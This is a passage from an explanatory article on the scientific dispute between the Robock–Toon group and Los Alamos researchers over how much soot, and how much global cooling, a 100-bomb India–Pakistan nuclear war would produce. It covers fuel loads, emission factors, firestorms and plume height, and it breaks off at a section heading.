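# The Reisner–Robock dispute over nuclear winter as a precedent for contested estimates of catastrophe

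## How burning cities could cool the planet, and the Robock–Toon estimate

The Reisner–Robock dispute is a disagreement among atmospheric scientists about how much a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would cool the Earth. Alan Robock of Rutgers University, Owen Brian Toon of the University of Colorado and their co-authors (the Robock–Toon group) have estimated since 2007 that dropping one hundred Hiroshima-size bombs on the two countries' cities would cool the planet by more than 1°C for several years. In 2018, Jon Reisner and co-authors at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled a war of the same size and found only slight cooling.

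### From fire to failed harvest

Both groups reason from the same chain of causes, which begins with ignition. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, distinguishes two sources of fire after a nuclear explosion over a city. The flash of heat ignites whatever can burn in its path. The blast wave then breaks gas lines and damages equipment, which starts more fires in the wreckage. Where fuel is plentiful and the wind is light, the fires may merge into a firestorm, a stationary mass fire that draws in air from all sides and feeds a single strong rising column.

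The smoke contains black carbon, or soot, which is made of dark particles from incomplete burning that absorb sunlight. Researchers measure the soot from a war in teragrams (Tg), each equal to a million metric tons. The soot's effect on the climate depends on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where weather happens, clouds and rain remove the particles within a week or so, a process called rainout. The stratosphere, the next layer up, has no rain, so soot can stay there for years.

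Smoke can reach the stratosphere in two stages. First, the fire's heat drives the plume upward, helped by the latent heat released as water vapour condenses. Soot that stops short of the stratosphere may then rise the rest of the way by self-lofting, in which sunlight heats the dark particles, the particles heat the surrounding air, and the warm air carries them upward.

Once in the stratosphere, the soot spreads around the globe and dims the sunlight at the surface. Land and sea cool, so less water evaporates and less rain falls. Frosts continue later into spring and start earlier in autumn, so some crops don't have time to ripen. The soot also heats the stratosphere, which speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone and lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground.

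Paul Crutzen and John Birks raised the possibility in 1982, in *The Atmosphere After a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon*. A year later, Richard Turco, Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues calculated the cooling that might follow a war between the superpowers. Their paper, *Nuclear Winter*, set off a political as well as scientific debate.

### How to count the soot

To estimate the soot from a fire, the National Academies committee uses a formula that Seiler and Crutzen published in 1980 for burning vegetation:

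soot emitted = area burned × fuel load × fraction burned × emission factor

The fuel load is the mass of burnable material per unit of ground area, usually given in grams per square centimetre (1 g/cm² equals 10 kg/m²). The emission factor is the mass of soot produced per unit mass of fuel burned. Because the four terms are multiplied together, an error in any one of them changes the total by the same proportion, so halving the fuel load halves the estimated soot.

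For the climate one more factor matters, and the dispute turns on it:

soot in the stratosphere = soot emitted × share that reaches the stratosphere

This share depends on the other terms. A heavier fuel load makes more soot and also a hotter fire, which lifts the soot higher, so an error in the fuel estimate can affect both the amount of soot and the height it reaches. Climate modellers usually start their calculations from a source term, the amount of soot and the height at which they place it, instead of simulating the fires.

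### The 100-bomb scenario

Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007), in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, supplied the source term for the severe estimate. In their scenario, India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs over the other's most densely populated districts. The total yield is 1.5 megatons, about 0.03% of the yield in the world's arsenals at the time. Toon and colleagues put India's arsenal at about 85 warheads and Pakistan's at about 52. They conceded that some might call the scenario implausible, since both countries would need to have their entire arsenals assembled and deliver them with a high rate of success.

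Robock, Toon and their colleagues assumed that each bomb would burn 13 km², the area that burned at Hiroshima. They found little direct research on the amount of burnable material in Indian or Pakistani cities, so they inferred it from population density, assuming that places with more people also have more houses, offices, furniture, petrol and roofing. An earlier inventory had estimated that the developed world contained about 11,400 Tg of burnable material around 1980, for about 1.1 billion people. From this they adopted a figure of 11 tons per person. A separate survey of land use in American cities implied between 8.7 and 17 tons per person, a range that includes their figure.

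People in poorer countries own less that can burn, so Toon and colleagues looked for proxies for fuel per person. Cities in the developing world had about 0.38 times as many vehicles per head as cities in the developed world and produced about half as much solid waste. Carbon dioxide emissions gave a ratio of one third on average, but only 0.16 for India and 0.1 for Pakistan. The team thought emissions understated the fuel in cities, since national averages include the countryside, and judged that fuel per city dweller was probably about half the developed-world level. They did not apply this reduction in their published totals, which use the full 11 tons per person everywhere.

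They assumed that everything in the fire zone burns. The emission factor, about 0.02 grams of soot per gram of fuel, is a weighted average over four kinds of fuel. Wood makes up 83% of the mass and yields about 1% of its weight as soot, while petroleum products, plastics and asphalt roofing yield 6 to 10%. They then took off 20% for soot rained out of the rising plume, which leaves 0.016. The deduction is small because observers of forest fires had found that dense smoke suppresses rain. The cloud's water is spread over so many particles that few drops grow heavy enough to fall.

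The sum is short enough to work by hand. The population density here is a round number for illustration, and the other values come from the paper:

- 30,000 people per km² × 13 km² = 390,000 people in the fire zone
- 390,000 people × 11 tons = about 4.3 million tons of fuel, or 4.3 Tg
- 4.3 Tg × 0.016 = about 0.07 Tg of soot per bomb, after rainout
- 0.07 Tg × 100 bombs = about 7 Tg

Using real population data, Toon and colleagues estimated that the fires would produce 3.67 Tg of soot in India and 2.9 Tg in Pakistan, or 6.6 Tg in total. If they had assumed half as much fuel per person, the total would have been 3.3 Tg.

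Toon and colleagues assign the same 11 tons of fuel to every person, so the most crowded districts get the heaviest fuel loads, regardless of how wealthy their residents are. They calculate an average of 35 g/cm² for Indian targets and 28 g/cm² for Pakistani ones, against 12 g/cm² for the fifty densest targets in the United States. They did have some evidence that Indian cities are not short of fuel, since a survey of Indian office buildings had found about as much burnable material per floor as in British ones. But the survey did not measure fuel per hectare of city, and later measurements of urban fuel are directly relevant to that question.

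They acknowledged that two of their assumptions, complete burning and a loss of only 20% of the smoke to rain, were "upper limits". In the other direction, an older study had estimated up to 63 g/cm² of fuel in the cores of dense American cities, five times what their own method gives for American targets. They concluded that fuel and smoke were probably not the largest uncertainties, and that the number and size of the bombs mattered more. A decade later, fuel was one of the main things the two groups argued about.

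The Robock–Toon group has since raised its estimate. Toon, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India*, repeated the calculation with newer population data and got 8.7 Tg for the same hundred bombs. They also withdrew the suggestion that fuel burdens in poorer countries might be half as large, saying that rural areas had skewed it. They acknowledged that less information was available to test the figures for Pakistan and India.

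### Why the soot starts in the upper troposphere

Where the smoke ends up has little to do with the bomb's fireball, which for a 15-kiloton bomb rises to about 6 km within minutes. At Hiroshima the fires took about half an hour to become widespread, and the violent mass fire lasted from about 11 a.m. to 3 p.m. Toon and colleagues estimated that the burning city gave off more than a thousand times as much heat as the bomb. If the fuel burned out in four hours, each square metre gave off about 170,000 watts of heat, some 130 times the intensity of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere.

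They had to use a handful of other fires to judge how high such a fire pushes its smoke. After the Allied bombing of Hamburg in 1943, the smoke cloud reached an estimated 9 km, and a 1986 computer simulation by Penner and colleagues gave 12 km directly above the fire and 8 km downwind. In 2001, a forest fire near Chisholm in Alberta, Canada, sent smoke straight into the lower stratosphere from a front about 25 km long and half a kilometre wide. The researchers who simulated that plume found that it had depended on an unstable atmosphere and special weather, so it could not serve as a general rule. At the other extreme, smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 stayed in the lowest layer of the air, because the wells stood about a kilometre apart and produced little heat for the area they covered.

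Toon and colleagues concluded from these cases and other simulations that a fire's width matters as well as its intensity. A fire more than about 10 km across can drive smoke deep into the stratosphere by itself, while one the size of Hamburg's leaves most of its smoke in the middle and upper troposphere. Because a 13 km² fire is only about 4 km across, they assumed no direct injection into the stratosphere. They spread the soot evenly between 300 and 150 millibars of pressure, roughly 9 to 13.5 km up, and relied on self-lofting to carry it into the stratosphere, which begins at 16 to 19 km over India and Pakistan.

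They called this choice conservative, which is probably true for the top of the plume but less so for the plume as a whole. Toon and colleagues noted that smoke leaves a rising column over a wide range of heights, and that a substantial fraction stays in the troposphere even with the tallest columns. Yet their source term puts all the soot that survives the first rain into the upper layer. In the 2019 paper, they acknowledged that their model may therefore carry some smoke too high when it would actually settle lower down.

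Evidence for the self-lofting stage is stronger than it was in 2007. Toon and colleagues pointed to forest fires in British Columbia in August 2017, whose smoke rose from 12 km to above 23 km in about two months as the sun heated it. Those fires put about 0.006 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, less than a five-hundredth of what the 100-bomb scenario requires. They confirm that sunlight can lift smoke that is already high up, but they don't show how much smoke a burning city would send that high.

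### What five teragrams did in the climate models

In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), Robock, Oman and colleagues described the war's likely smoke output as 1 to 5 Tg. They used the top of that range, which is still below 6.6 Tg, the sum of the published totals for India and Pakistan. They placed the 5 Tg in a single column of air over Pakistan, at 30°N, 70°E, on 15 May of the model year, using a NASA climate model with a full ocean. They ran this simulation three times, for ten years each, and compared the average with a run that had no smoke.

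The soot rose to near the top of the stratosphere. At its peak, it cut the sunlight absorbed by the surface by a global average of 15 watts per square metre. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo, the largest of the twentieth century by this measure, cut it by about 4. Volcanic haze also clears much faster, because its particles reflect more sunlight than they absorb, so sunlight does little to heat and lift them. Their mass falls with an e-folding time (the time a quantity takes to shrink to about 37% of its starting value) of one year, while Robock and colleagues found six years for the soot. Summers cooled by several degrees over large parts of North America and Eurasia, including most of the grain-growing regions.

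In 2014, Mills, Toon and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, using a different model that reaches up to about 140 km instead of 80 and calculates ozone chemistry. They put the same 5 Tg of soot in the same layer, but spread it over most of India and Pakistan and let rain act on it from the start. The NASA model had treated fresh soot as water-repellent for about a day, long enough for nearly all of it to escape removal by rain. In the newer run, rain removed more than a quarter of the soot, and 3.6 Tg reached the middle atmosphere.

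| | Robock and colleagues | Mills and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Soot at the start | 5 Tg | 5 Tg |
| Soot that escaped early rainout | nearly all | 3.6 Tg |
| E-folding time of the soot | 6 years | 8.7 years |
| Largest global average cooling | 1.25°C | 1.6°C |
| Cooling after ten years | 0.5°C | 1.1°C |
| Largest fall in global precipitation | about 9% | 9% |
| Global ozone loss, years two to five | not calculated | 20–25% |

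Less soot thus produced a longer cooling. Mills and colleagues attributed this partly to the soot rising higher in their model and partly to a feedback. Air normally rises into the stratosphere in the tropics and sinks near the poles, carrying particles down with it. Soot weakens this circulation by warming the stratosphere and cooling the surface, and in the simulation the tropical updraft slowed by more than half. The ocean also prolonged the cooling. Its upper 100 metres stayed more than half a degree colder for twelve years, sea ice spread and reflected more sunlight, and surface temperatures had not fully recovered after 26 years.

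Ozone loss reached 30 to 40% in the middle latitudes. Over the most populous parts of North America and southern Europe, the midday ultraviolet index in June rose to between 12 and 21. The World Health Organization describes anything above 11 as extreme. Frost shortened the growing season by 10 to 40 days a year for five years across the world's farming regions. Robock and colleagues had found similar reductions in the first year of their own simulation, and warned that crops that need the whole season might fail completely.

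Mills and colleagues also compared their results with those of a third model, run by Stenke and colleagues in 2013. That model produced similar peak cooling, but it lost about 2 Tg of soot to early rain and the rest faster, with an e-folding time of 4 to 4.6 years. After a decade it had at most 0.14 Tg of soot left, compared with 1.1 Tg in the Mills model. The models therefore differ a good deal on how long the cold would last, but much less on how deep it would be.

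All three, however, began with 5 Tg of soot already in the upper troposphere. Their agreement therefore supports the claim that soot at that height would cool the surface, but it isn't evidence about the fires. Robock and colleagues also tested how much the amount and initial height of the soot matter. With 1 Tg instead of 5, the changes in temperature and rainfall after one year were about a fifth as large. When they released the full 5 Tg in the lower troposphere, about half of it disappeared within 15 days, but the other half still rose into the stratosphere. This second result supports the severe estimate, since it suggests that even a weak plume might do considerable harm. But the model's grid cells are hundreds of kilometres wide, and Robock and colleagues cautioned that such a coarse grid might not represent the soot's rise properly.

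### Larger wars

The group has since applied the same method to bigger arsenals. In 2019, Toon and colleagues modelled a war in 2025 in which India explodes 100 weapons over urban targets in Pakistan and Pakistan explodes 150 over urban targets in India. They calculated that the war would produce 16.1 Tg of soot with 15-kiloton weapons, 27.3 Tg with 50-kiloton weapons and 36.6 Tg with 100-kiloton weapons. The direct effects would kill between 50 and 125 million people. The abstract gives a global cooling of 2 to 5°C, while the detailed results range from 1.25 to 6.5°C. Plant growth on land would fall by 15 to 30% for several years, a loss similar to the 14 to 26% that people use for food, fibre and fuel.

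In *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia*, Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019) assumed 150 Tg of soot, thirty times the amount in the 100-bomb scenario. They compared a run in the newer model with an older run in the NASA model, and the global average temperature fell by more than 8°C in both. By comparison, the coldest part of the last ice age was about 3 to 8°C colder than the centuries before industrialisation.

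In 2022, Xia, Robock and colleagues extended the work from climate to deaths from famine in *Global food insecurity and famine*. They put the climate results for wars producing 5 to 150 Tg of soot into models of crops and fisheries, and estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The 2 billion figure is for the larger South Asian wars in the 2019 paper, not the hundred-bomb war over which the two groups disagree.

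## The Los Alamos estimate and the exchange of 2018 and 2019

The climate simulations behind the severe estimate all began with soot already in the upper troposphere. The Los Alamos group instead tried to calculate how much soot gets that high. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) simulated the fireball, the fire and the rise of the smoke for the same 100-bomb scenario, then fed the soot into a climate model.

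Hess (2020), a retired atmospheric scientist from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, compared the methods of the Los Alamos group and Mills and colleagues in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*. Hess pointed out that both groups had used the same climate model, the Community Earth System Model, and had set it up in similar ways. Their opposite conclusions therefore come mainly from differences in the soot they put into the model.

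### Simulating one burning suburb

The Los Alamos group used HIGRAD-FIRETEC, a pair of linked programs. HIGRAD calculates how the air moves, and FIRETEC calculates how fuel ignites, burns and passes heat to the fuel around it. Simulating 40 minutes of fire took 5,000 processors about 96 hours. The group multiplied the soot from one fire by a hundred to represent the war.

The simulated target was a generic suburb of Atlanta, Georgia, 10 km by 10 km. The group had data on the buildings, vegetation and fuel there and, as Hess explained, staff at a nuclear weapons laboratory were reluctant to pick a foreign city. The bomb exploded 324 metres above the ground, about half the height of the Hiroshima explosion. Its heat started fires at 400,000 points, which merged into one mass fire with strong inward winds and little outward spread. The group left out secondary ignitions, such as those from the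 broken gas lines that fed the fires at Hiroshima.

They simulated two versions of the fire. In the rubble case, the blast knocks down buildings near the centre, and debris that can't burn covers much of the fuel. The fire there smoulders for lack of oxygen, surrounded by a ring of flames. In the no-rubble case, the fuel stays exposed, so the fire burns more fiercely and drives a stronger plume. The National Academies committee called the rubble case more realistic and the no-rubble case the worst case.

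The group also deliberately set soot production high. FIRETEC had no model of how soot forms, so they assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot. According to the National Academies, this equals an emission factor of 1,000 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel. Toon and colleagues had used about 20 grams per kilogram.

Other choices worked in the opposite direction. The simulated air was dry, so no clouds formed, and the plume gained no latent heat and lost no soot to rain. The air was also weakly stable, so it slightly resisted vertical motion. The Los Alamos group described this as a worst-case setting chosen to help the plume rise. But unstable air would have helped it rise more, and the National Academies committee considers firestorms more likely in unstable air.

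### Slight cooling, and a run that reproduced the severe result

In the no-rubble case, the hundred fires produced 3.69 Tg of soot. Updrafts in the lower troposphere reached about 100 metres per second at first, but 3.46 Tg of the soot stayed below 12 km. The Los Alamos group treated 12 km as the bottom of the stratosphere, but over India and Pakistan the stratosphere begins several kilometres higher, so even the soot above 12 km had to rise by self-lofting to reach it.

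The group then added the soot to the climate model over India and Pakistan, at the heights the fire simulation had produced. They ran the model several times from slightly different starting weather and compared the results with runs without soot, to separate the war's effect from ordinary variation. Rain removed 78% of the soot within two months. Reisner and colleagues found statistically significant effects on global surface temperature only in the first five years, and these were concentrated in the far north. They called significant global cooling from such a war "highly unlikely", and cited large forest fires and volcanic eruptions as supporting evidence.

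They also ran the same climate model with 5 Tg of soot at the height that Mills and colleagues had used. The effects on temperature and rainfall were similar to those in the earlier studies and lasted a decade or longer. This run is the most informative in the study because it confirms that the two groups agree on what 5 Tg of soot would do at that height, even though they disagree about whether burning cities would put it there.

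The abstract adds that none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. If that includes the 5 Tg run, the Los Alamos group must be reserving the term for cooling greater than the 1.6°C that Mills and colleagues found. Hess, by contrast, called the Mills result a nuclear winter.

### Soot emitted and soot that stays up

Both of the runs below used the Los Alamos group's climate model, so they differ only in the soot it received.

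| | Soot placed as in Mills and colleagues | Soot from the simulated fires, no rubble |
|---|---|---|
| Soot at the start | 5 Tg | 3.7 Tg |
| Part of it above 12 km | about 1.7 Tg | 0.24 Tg |
| Soot left after the early rain | 3.4 Tg | 0.8 Tg |
| E-folding time | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |

The 1.7 Tg figure is calculated from the source term, which spreads the soot evenly between 300 and 150 millibars. A third of that air, and therefore a third of the soot, lies above the 200 millibar level, about 12 km up.

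The two estimates start with amounts of soot that differ by a factor of only 1.4. The factor is about 7 for soot above 12 km and about 4 after the early rain. It falls because soot keeps rising in the climate model after the fire simulation ends, which increases the Los Alamos total from 0.24 Tg to 0.8 Tg. The gap later widens again because the smaller amount of soot also clears twice as fast. At constant rates of decline, the difference would be about eightfold after five years and fourteenfold after ten.

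The 0.24 Tg figure is for a fire 40 minutes old, while the 3.6 Tg that Mills and colleagues found in the middle atmosphere includes soot that sunlight had since lifted. Comparing the two directly would suggest a misleading fifteenfold gap.

The two groups started with similar soot totals but also disagreed, by a much larger margin, about how much fuel burned. Toon and colleagues assumed 16 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel after rainout, so 5 Tg of soot requires about 310 Tg of burned fuel. The Los Alamos group used 1,000 grams per kilogram, so its fires burned less than 4 Tg. The Robock–Toon group burned about eighty times as much fuel, and the totals are close only because the Los Alamos group turned each kilogram into some fifty times as much soot.

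The Los Alamos group later wrote that its emission factor was 10 to 100 times too high. Correcting it without changing the simulated fire would leave at most 0.4 Tg of soot in total. The National Academies committee judged that measured emission factors would have made the climate effect in this study too small to distinguish from natural variation. The conclusion then depends on whether a real fire would burn as little fuel as the simulated one.

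### Too little fuel

Robock, Toon and Bardeen published a comment on the study in 2019, and one of their main objections concerned the amount of fuel. They calculated that the Atlanta suburb had 0.91 g/cm² of fuel across the whole 100 km², and only 0.14 g/cm² in the central 13 km² that they took as the target area. By the Robock–Toon group's estimates, every Indian and Pakistani target in the scenario had more than ten times as much.

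In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), Reisner, Koo and colleagues reported two new fire simulations, both without rubble. In one, they raised the original fuel load about fourfold, to roughly the minimum for a firestorm. In the other, they spread fuel evenly over the ground at 72 g/cm², near the top of the range that Toon and colleagues had calculated for Indian and Pakistani targets. The totals below are for a hundred bombs.

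| Fire simulation | Fuel load | Soot emitted | Soot above 12 km | Share above 12 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with rubble | about 1 g/cm² | 3.16 Tg | 0.20 Tg | 6.2% |
| Original, no rubble | about 1 g/cm² | 3.69 Tg | 0.24 Tg | 6.4% |
| Fourfold fuel, no rubble | about 4 g/cm² | 8.45 Tg | 0.46 Tg | 5.5% |
| Even fuel, no rubble | 72 g/cm² | 23.8 Tg | 1.53 Tg | 6.4% |

Quadrupling the fuel about doubled the soot, and increasing the fuel roughly seventyfold produced about six times as much soot. The Los Alamos group attributed this to a shortage of oxygen. An intense fire uses up oxygen faster than incoming air can replace it, so much of the extra fuel can't burn.

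With the heaviest fuel load, the fires put 1.53 Tg above 12 km, nearly as much as the 1.7 Tg in the source term of Mills and colleagues. The Los Alamos group did not take this as support for the severe estimate, because their emission factor was at least ten times too high. Dividing the 23.8 Tg of soot by ten gives 2.4 Tg, less than the 3.7 Tg they had already put through the climate model. They concluded that 3.7 Tg was an upper bound even for cities with much more fuel. This holds only if the fires produce most of their soot within the 40 minutes the group simulated.

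### The missing firestorm

Both groups said they were modelling the worst case, but Hess noted that they meant different things by it. Mills and colleagues meant a firestorm like the one at Hiroshima, while the Los Alamos group had modelled a mass conflagration, a large fire that grows from many separate ignition points, as in the bombing of Tokyo. Robock, Toon and Bardeen argued that the Los Alamos results were hard to interpret until the group had shown that its model could produce a firestorm.

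The usual criteria for a firestorm come from the mass fires of the Second World War. At least half the structures in an area of 1.3 km² or more must burn at once, with at least 4 g/cm² of fuel and a surface wind below 3.6 metres per second. In their reply, the Los Alamos group conceded that their original fire was not a firestorm. They considered their run with 72 g/cm² of fuel a firestorm, with inward and upward winds of nearly 180 metres per second, but the share of soot above 12 km was no larger than in the original run. In their model, at least, a firestorm doesn't by itself lift a larger share of the soot that high in the first 40 minutes.

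They also argued that firestorms are unlikely in the dense centres of Indian and Pakistani cities. They judged from satellite images on Google Earth that these cities consist mainly of concrete buildings, whereas most of Hiroshima's were wooden. Concrete doesn't burn easily, and the group expected the blast to bring the buildings down and bury much of their contents. A 15-kiloton bomb would then leave a wide area in the middle of the fire where little burns. A firestorm becomes less likely as the edge of this area gets closer to the outer edge of the flames.

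The evidence for this argument is thin. Images from above show roofs and walls, but not the furniture, paper and plastics inside. In the group's own simulations, rubble reduced emitted soot by only 14% and soot above 12 km by only 17%. The group expected a much larger reduction where fuel is dense, but neither of the new runs included rubble.

### Wind and moisture

Robock, Toon and Bardeen also objected that the simulated winds were stronger than is typical of Atlanta. Strong wind tilts a plume and can turn a stationary fire into a moving one. The Los Alamos group replied that their surface wind was 2.4 metres per second, below the limit of 3.6 for a firestorm. The wind alone therefore did not rule out a firestorm, but the reply doesn't establish that it was typical of Atlanta.

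The objection about moisture is more serious. Robock, Toon and Bardeen wrote that earlier studies had found latent heat essential to lofting smoke, and that the dry simulation omitted this major source of lift. They cited the 2017 fires in British Columbia, whose smoke reached the stratosphere through clouds the fires had formed, despite any rain that fell.

The Los Alamos group had already acknowledged the omission in the original paper and planned to study it. They now answered that the same clouds can also wash soot out, possibly removing much more than the 20% that the Robock–Toon group assumed. They said the Canadian fires were a poor guide to a city in humid air because they had burned in very dry conditions that suppressed rain. But they agreed that the question needed more research. This is a large concession, because their estimate depends on how high the smoke goes, and a dry simulation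 can't show whether the added lift or the added rain would matter more.

### Forty minutes of fire

Robock, Toon and Bardeen pointed out that the fires at Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo had burned for many hours. The Los Alamos group had reported that their simulated fire was rapidly dying down at 40 minutes but had not published the rate at which it gave off heat, so readers couldn't tell whether the fuel had run out.

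In their reply, the group argued that the early stage of the fire is what matters for climate. Fine fuels such as paper burn within about half an hour, using up oxygen and sending up a burst of heat that makes the air above more stable and harder for later smoke to penetrate. Thick fuels such as furniture burn or smoulder for longer, but produce less soot and lift less of it. The group suggested that wartime firestorms such as Dresden's had kept going partly because incendiary bombs supplied extra fast-burning fuel.

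Their own results give some reason for doubt. In the rubble case the fires had emitted 2.39 Tg of soot after 20 minutes and 3.16 Tg after 40, so about a quarter of the total came in the second half of the run. The run with 72 g/cm² raises a bigger problem, as a rough calculation shows:

- 72 g/cm² is 720 kg/m², so the 13 km² that burned at Hiroshima would hold about 9.4 Tg of fuel
- 23.8 Tg of soot from a hundred fires is about 0.24 Tg per fire
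- at 1,000 grams of soot per kilogram, each fire had burned about 0.24 Tg of fuel, or 2.5% of the 9.4 Tg

According to the National Academies, a real firestorm consumes nearly all the fuel within it except what lies under rubble. If each bomb burned all 9.4 Tg of fuel, at 20 grams of soot per kilogram, it would produce about 0.19 Tg of soot, and the hundred bombs about 19 Tg. Therefore, 3.7 Tg is an upper bound only if most of the fuel never burns or the soot stays low in the atmosphere. The Los Alamos group gave physical reasons to expect the soot to stay low, but did not run the simulation long enough to test them.

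They also compared their soot total with Hiroshima's. One simulated no-rubble fire emitted 0.037 Tg, while they put the whole Hiroshima firestorm at about 0.02 Tg. But the standard formula also gives 0.02 Tg for their Hiroshima fuel load of 10 g/cm² over 13 km², at 16 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel. Their figure probably came from a similar calculation, since nobody measured the soot at the time. The comparison also does not test how high the smoke rose.

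### Where the exchange left the two groups

By the end of 2019 the Los Alamos group had conceded that the fire in their original simulation was not a firestorm and that they could not yet say what effect moisture would have. Hess reported that they also admitted their simulations did not represent Indian or Pakistani cities. The group still maintained that the simulations showed what to expect from a nuclear explosion above a city, with a huge number of fires starting at once and an intense early burst of heat.

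In their reply, Reisner and his colleagues described their 2018 study as the first to use physics-based models for both the production and the lofting of soot. The Robock–Toon group had only inferred the smoke's height from a few past fires and older simulations. This was a fair criticism, because even an incomplete fire simulation is an attempt to calculate something that the severe estimate assumes.

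Reisner gave a seminar on the problem in November 2019 at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, where Mills worked, and asked other scientists to help reduce the uncertainties. As Hess recounted, Reisner estimated that a significant effect on climate would require attacks on at least 50 to 100 cities in one region. More recent simulations had not produced a firestorm over Los Angeles or Chicago, even with a 100-kiloton weapon. The Los Alamos group was by then adding soot chemistry, cloud formation and latent heat to its fire model, and testing whether modern building materials would burn.

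## Later evidence on fuel, firestorms, moist air and rain

New plume simulations, large wildfires and surveys of buildings now provide evidence on how much soot burning cities would send into the upper troposphere, the main question left open in 2019. The evidence on moisture supports the Robock–Toon group, but the evidence on fuel suggests that neither group's figures fit a South Asian city.

### How much fuel a city holds

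The National Academies committee collected the available fuel surveys, many of which are older than the dispute. Bush and colleagues estimated in 1991 that American cities held 1.4 to 2.1 grams of fuel per square centimetre of ground. Residential districts ranged from 0.77 g/cm² in the South to 2.3 g/cm² in the Northeast. The Los Alamos group's Atlanta suburb averaged 0.91 g/cm², so it was ordinary for its region.

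The surveys for India and Pakistan cover only individual buildings. In 1991 and 1992, engineers listed everything burnable in 35 residential buildings in Kanpur, in northern India, and found an average of 30 kg per square metre of floor. Housing surveys in eastern China and Serbia found 25 and 38 kg, so the amount in Indian homes doesn't seem unusually low.

| | Fuel load (g/cm²) | Measured per area of |
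|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos group's suburb | 0.91 | ground |
| American cities | 1.4–2.1 | ground |
| Offices in Kanpur | 1.9 | floor |
| Housing in Kanpur | 3.0 | floor |
| Offices in Islamabad | 3.2 | floor |
| Usual firestorm threshold | 4 | ground |
| Hamburg, 1943 | 15–20 | ground |
| Toon and colleagues' average for Pakistani targets | 28 | ground |
| Toon and colleagues' average for Indian targets | 35 | ground |

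The floor figures can't go straight into the soot formula, which needs fuel per area of ground. Streets and yards lower the figure, while each extra storey raises it:

fuel per area of ground = fuel per area of floor × number of storeys × share of ground that buildings cover

If four-storey buildings covered half the ground in a district and held as much fuel as Kanpur's housing, 3.0 g per cm² of floor, the district would have 6 g of fuel per cm² of ground. That is above the firestorm threshold and more than six times the average in the Los Alamos suburb, but about a sixth of what Toon and colleagues calculated for Indian targets. To reach their 35 g/cm² with housing like Kanpur's, a district would need nearly 12 square metres of floor for every square metre of ground.

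Their assumption of 11 tons per person has the same problem. At Kanpur's average fuel load, 11 tons is the fuel in about 370 square metres of housing, far more than a resident of a crowded district is likely to have. Shops, warehouses, vehicles and petrol stocks also hold fuel, and one storeroom in Kanpur held 13 g/cm², but these sources would have to hold most of the city's fuel to make up the difference.

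Fuel per person also varies with land use within a city. In Washington, D.C., Frishcosy and colleagues found between 3.2 and 37.9 tons per person. A district of offices or warehouses has few residents and therefore a lot of fuel per resident. Toon and colleagues applied a citywide average to the most crowded districts, which probably overstates the fuel there.

Toon and colleagues' figure of 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel also looks high. In 2023, Holder and colleagues recommended 7.7 grams for burning buildings, based on a synthesis of measurements. Burning oil produces much more, with estimates of 39 and 53 grams for slicks from the Deepwater Horizon spill, so petrol and plastics could raise a city's average. Most measurements for urban materials come from small experimental fires, and they vary widely.

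A rough calculation shows how much these two corrections matter for the 100-bomb scenario:

- 6 g/cm² over 13 km² is 0.78 Tg of fuel per fire, or 78 Tg for a hundred fires
- at 20 grams of soot per kilogram, 78 Tg of fuel produces about 1.6 Tg of soot
- at 7.7 grams per kilogram, it produces about 0.6 Tg

Both totals assume that everything burns and that no soot rains out. If the climate responds in proportion to the soot, as Robock and colleagues found when they tested 1 Tg, the planet would cool by a few tenths of a degree at most. The severe result requires 5 Tg to remain after rainout. At Toon and colleagues' emission factor, that would take about 24 g/cm² of fuel in each of the hundred fire zones, which is more than the estimates for Hamburg, one of the worst firestorms of the Second World War.

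### Firestorms and concrete cities

The usual minimum fuel load for a firestorm comes from a single city, Hiroshima, which Rodden and colleagues estimated in 1965 had contained 3.9 g/cm² of fuel. The Los Alamos group used 10 g/cm² for Hiroshima. If their figure is more accurate, a firestorm may need more than 3.9 g/cm², and a district with 6 g/cm² might not have enough fuel.

The atomic bombing of Nagasaki did not produce a firestorm like Hiroshima's, and the fire there covered only about a quarter as much ground. The National Academies report gives three possible reasons: there was less fuel, open gaps acted as firebreaks, and hills shielded parts of the city from the flash of heat. Many climate studies assume that every bomb starts a mass fire, which the committee considers unlikely. It knew of no climate study that had applied the firestorm criteria.

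The wartime record is less favourable to the Los Alamos group on fire duration. The Hamburg fire peaked two to three hours after the bombing and burned for five or six, far longer than the 40 minutes the group simulated. Incendiary bombs may have prolonged that fire, as the group suggested, but they can't explain the duration at Hiroshima, where reports range from 4 to 12 hours.

Evidence about concrete cities is scarce. In Kanpur's offices, movable contents made up 88% of the fuel, so a building with a concrete frame can still contain plenty to burn. But collapsing concrete could bury those contents. According to the National Academies, rubble may reduce the initial fires by up to 30 or 40% in some cases, and it could greatly reduce the share of fuel that burns in districts built mainly of concrete. Its effect on the later spread of fire is unclear. Earlier studies of nuclear winter assumed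 that anywhere from 19 to 75% of urban fuel would burn, with little data to support any figure. Toon and colleagues assumed that all of it would burn, which is plausible only inside a firestorm.

But smoke may not need a firestorm to reach the stratosphere, as the Chisholm forest fire showed. The plume's height also depends on the air above the fire.

### Plume height in dry and moist air

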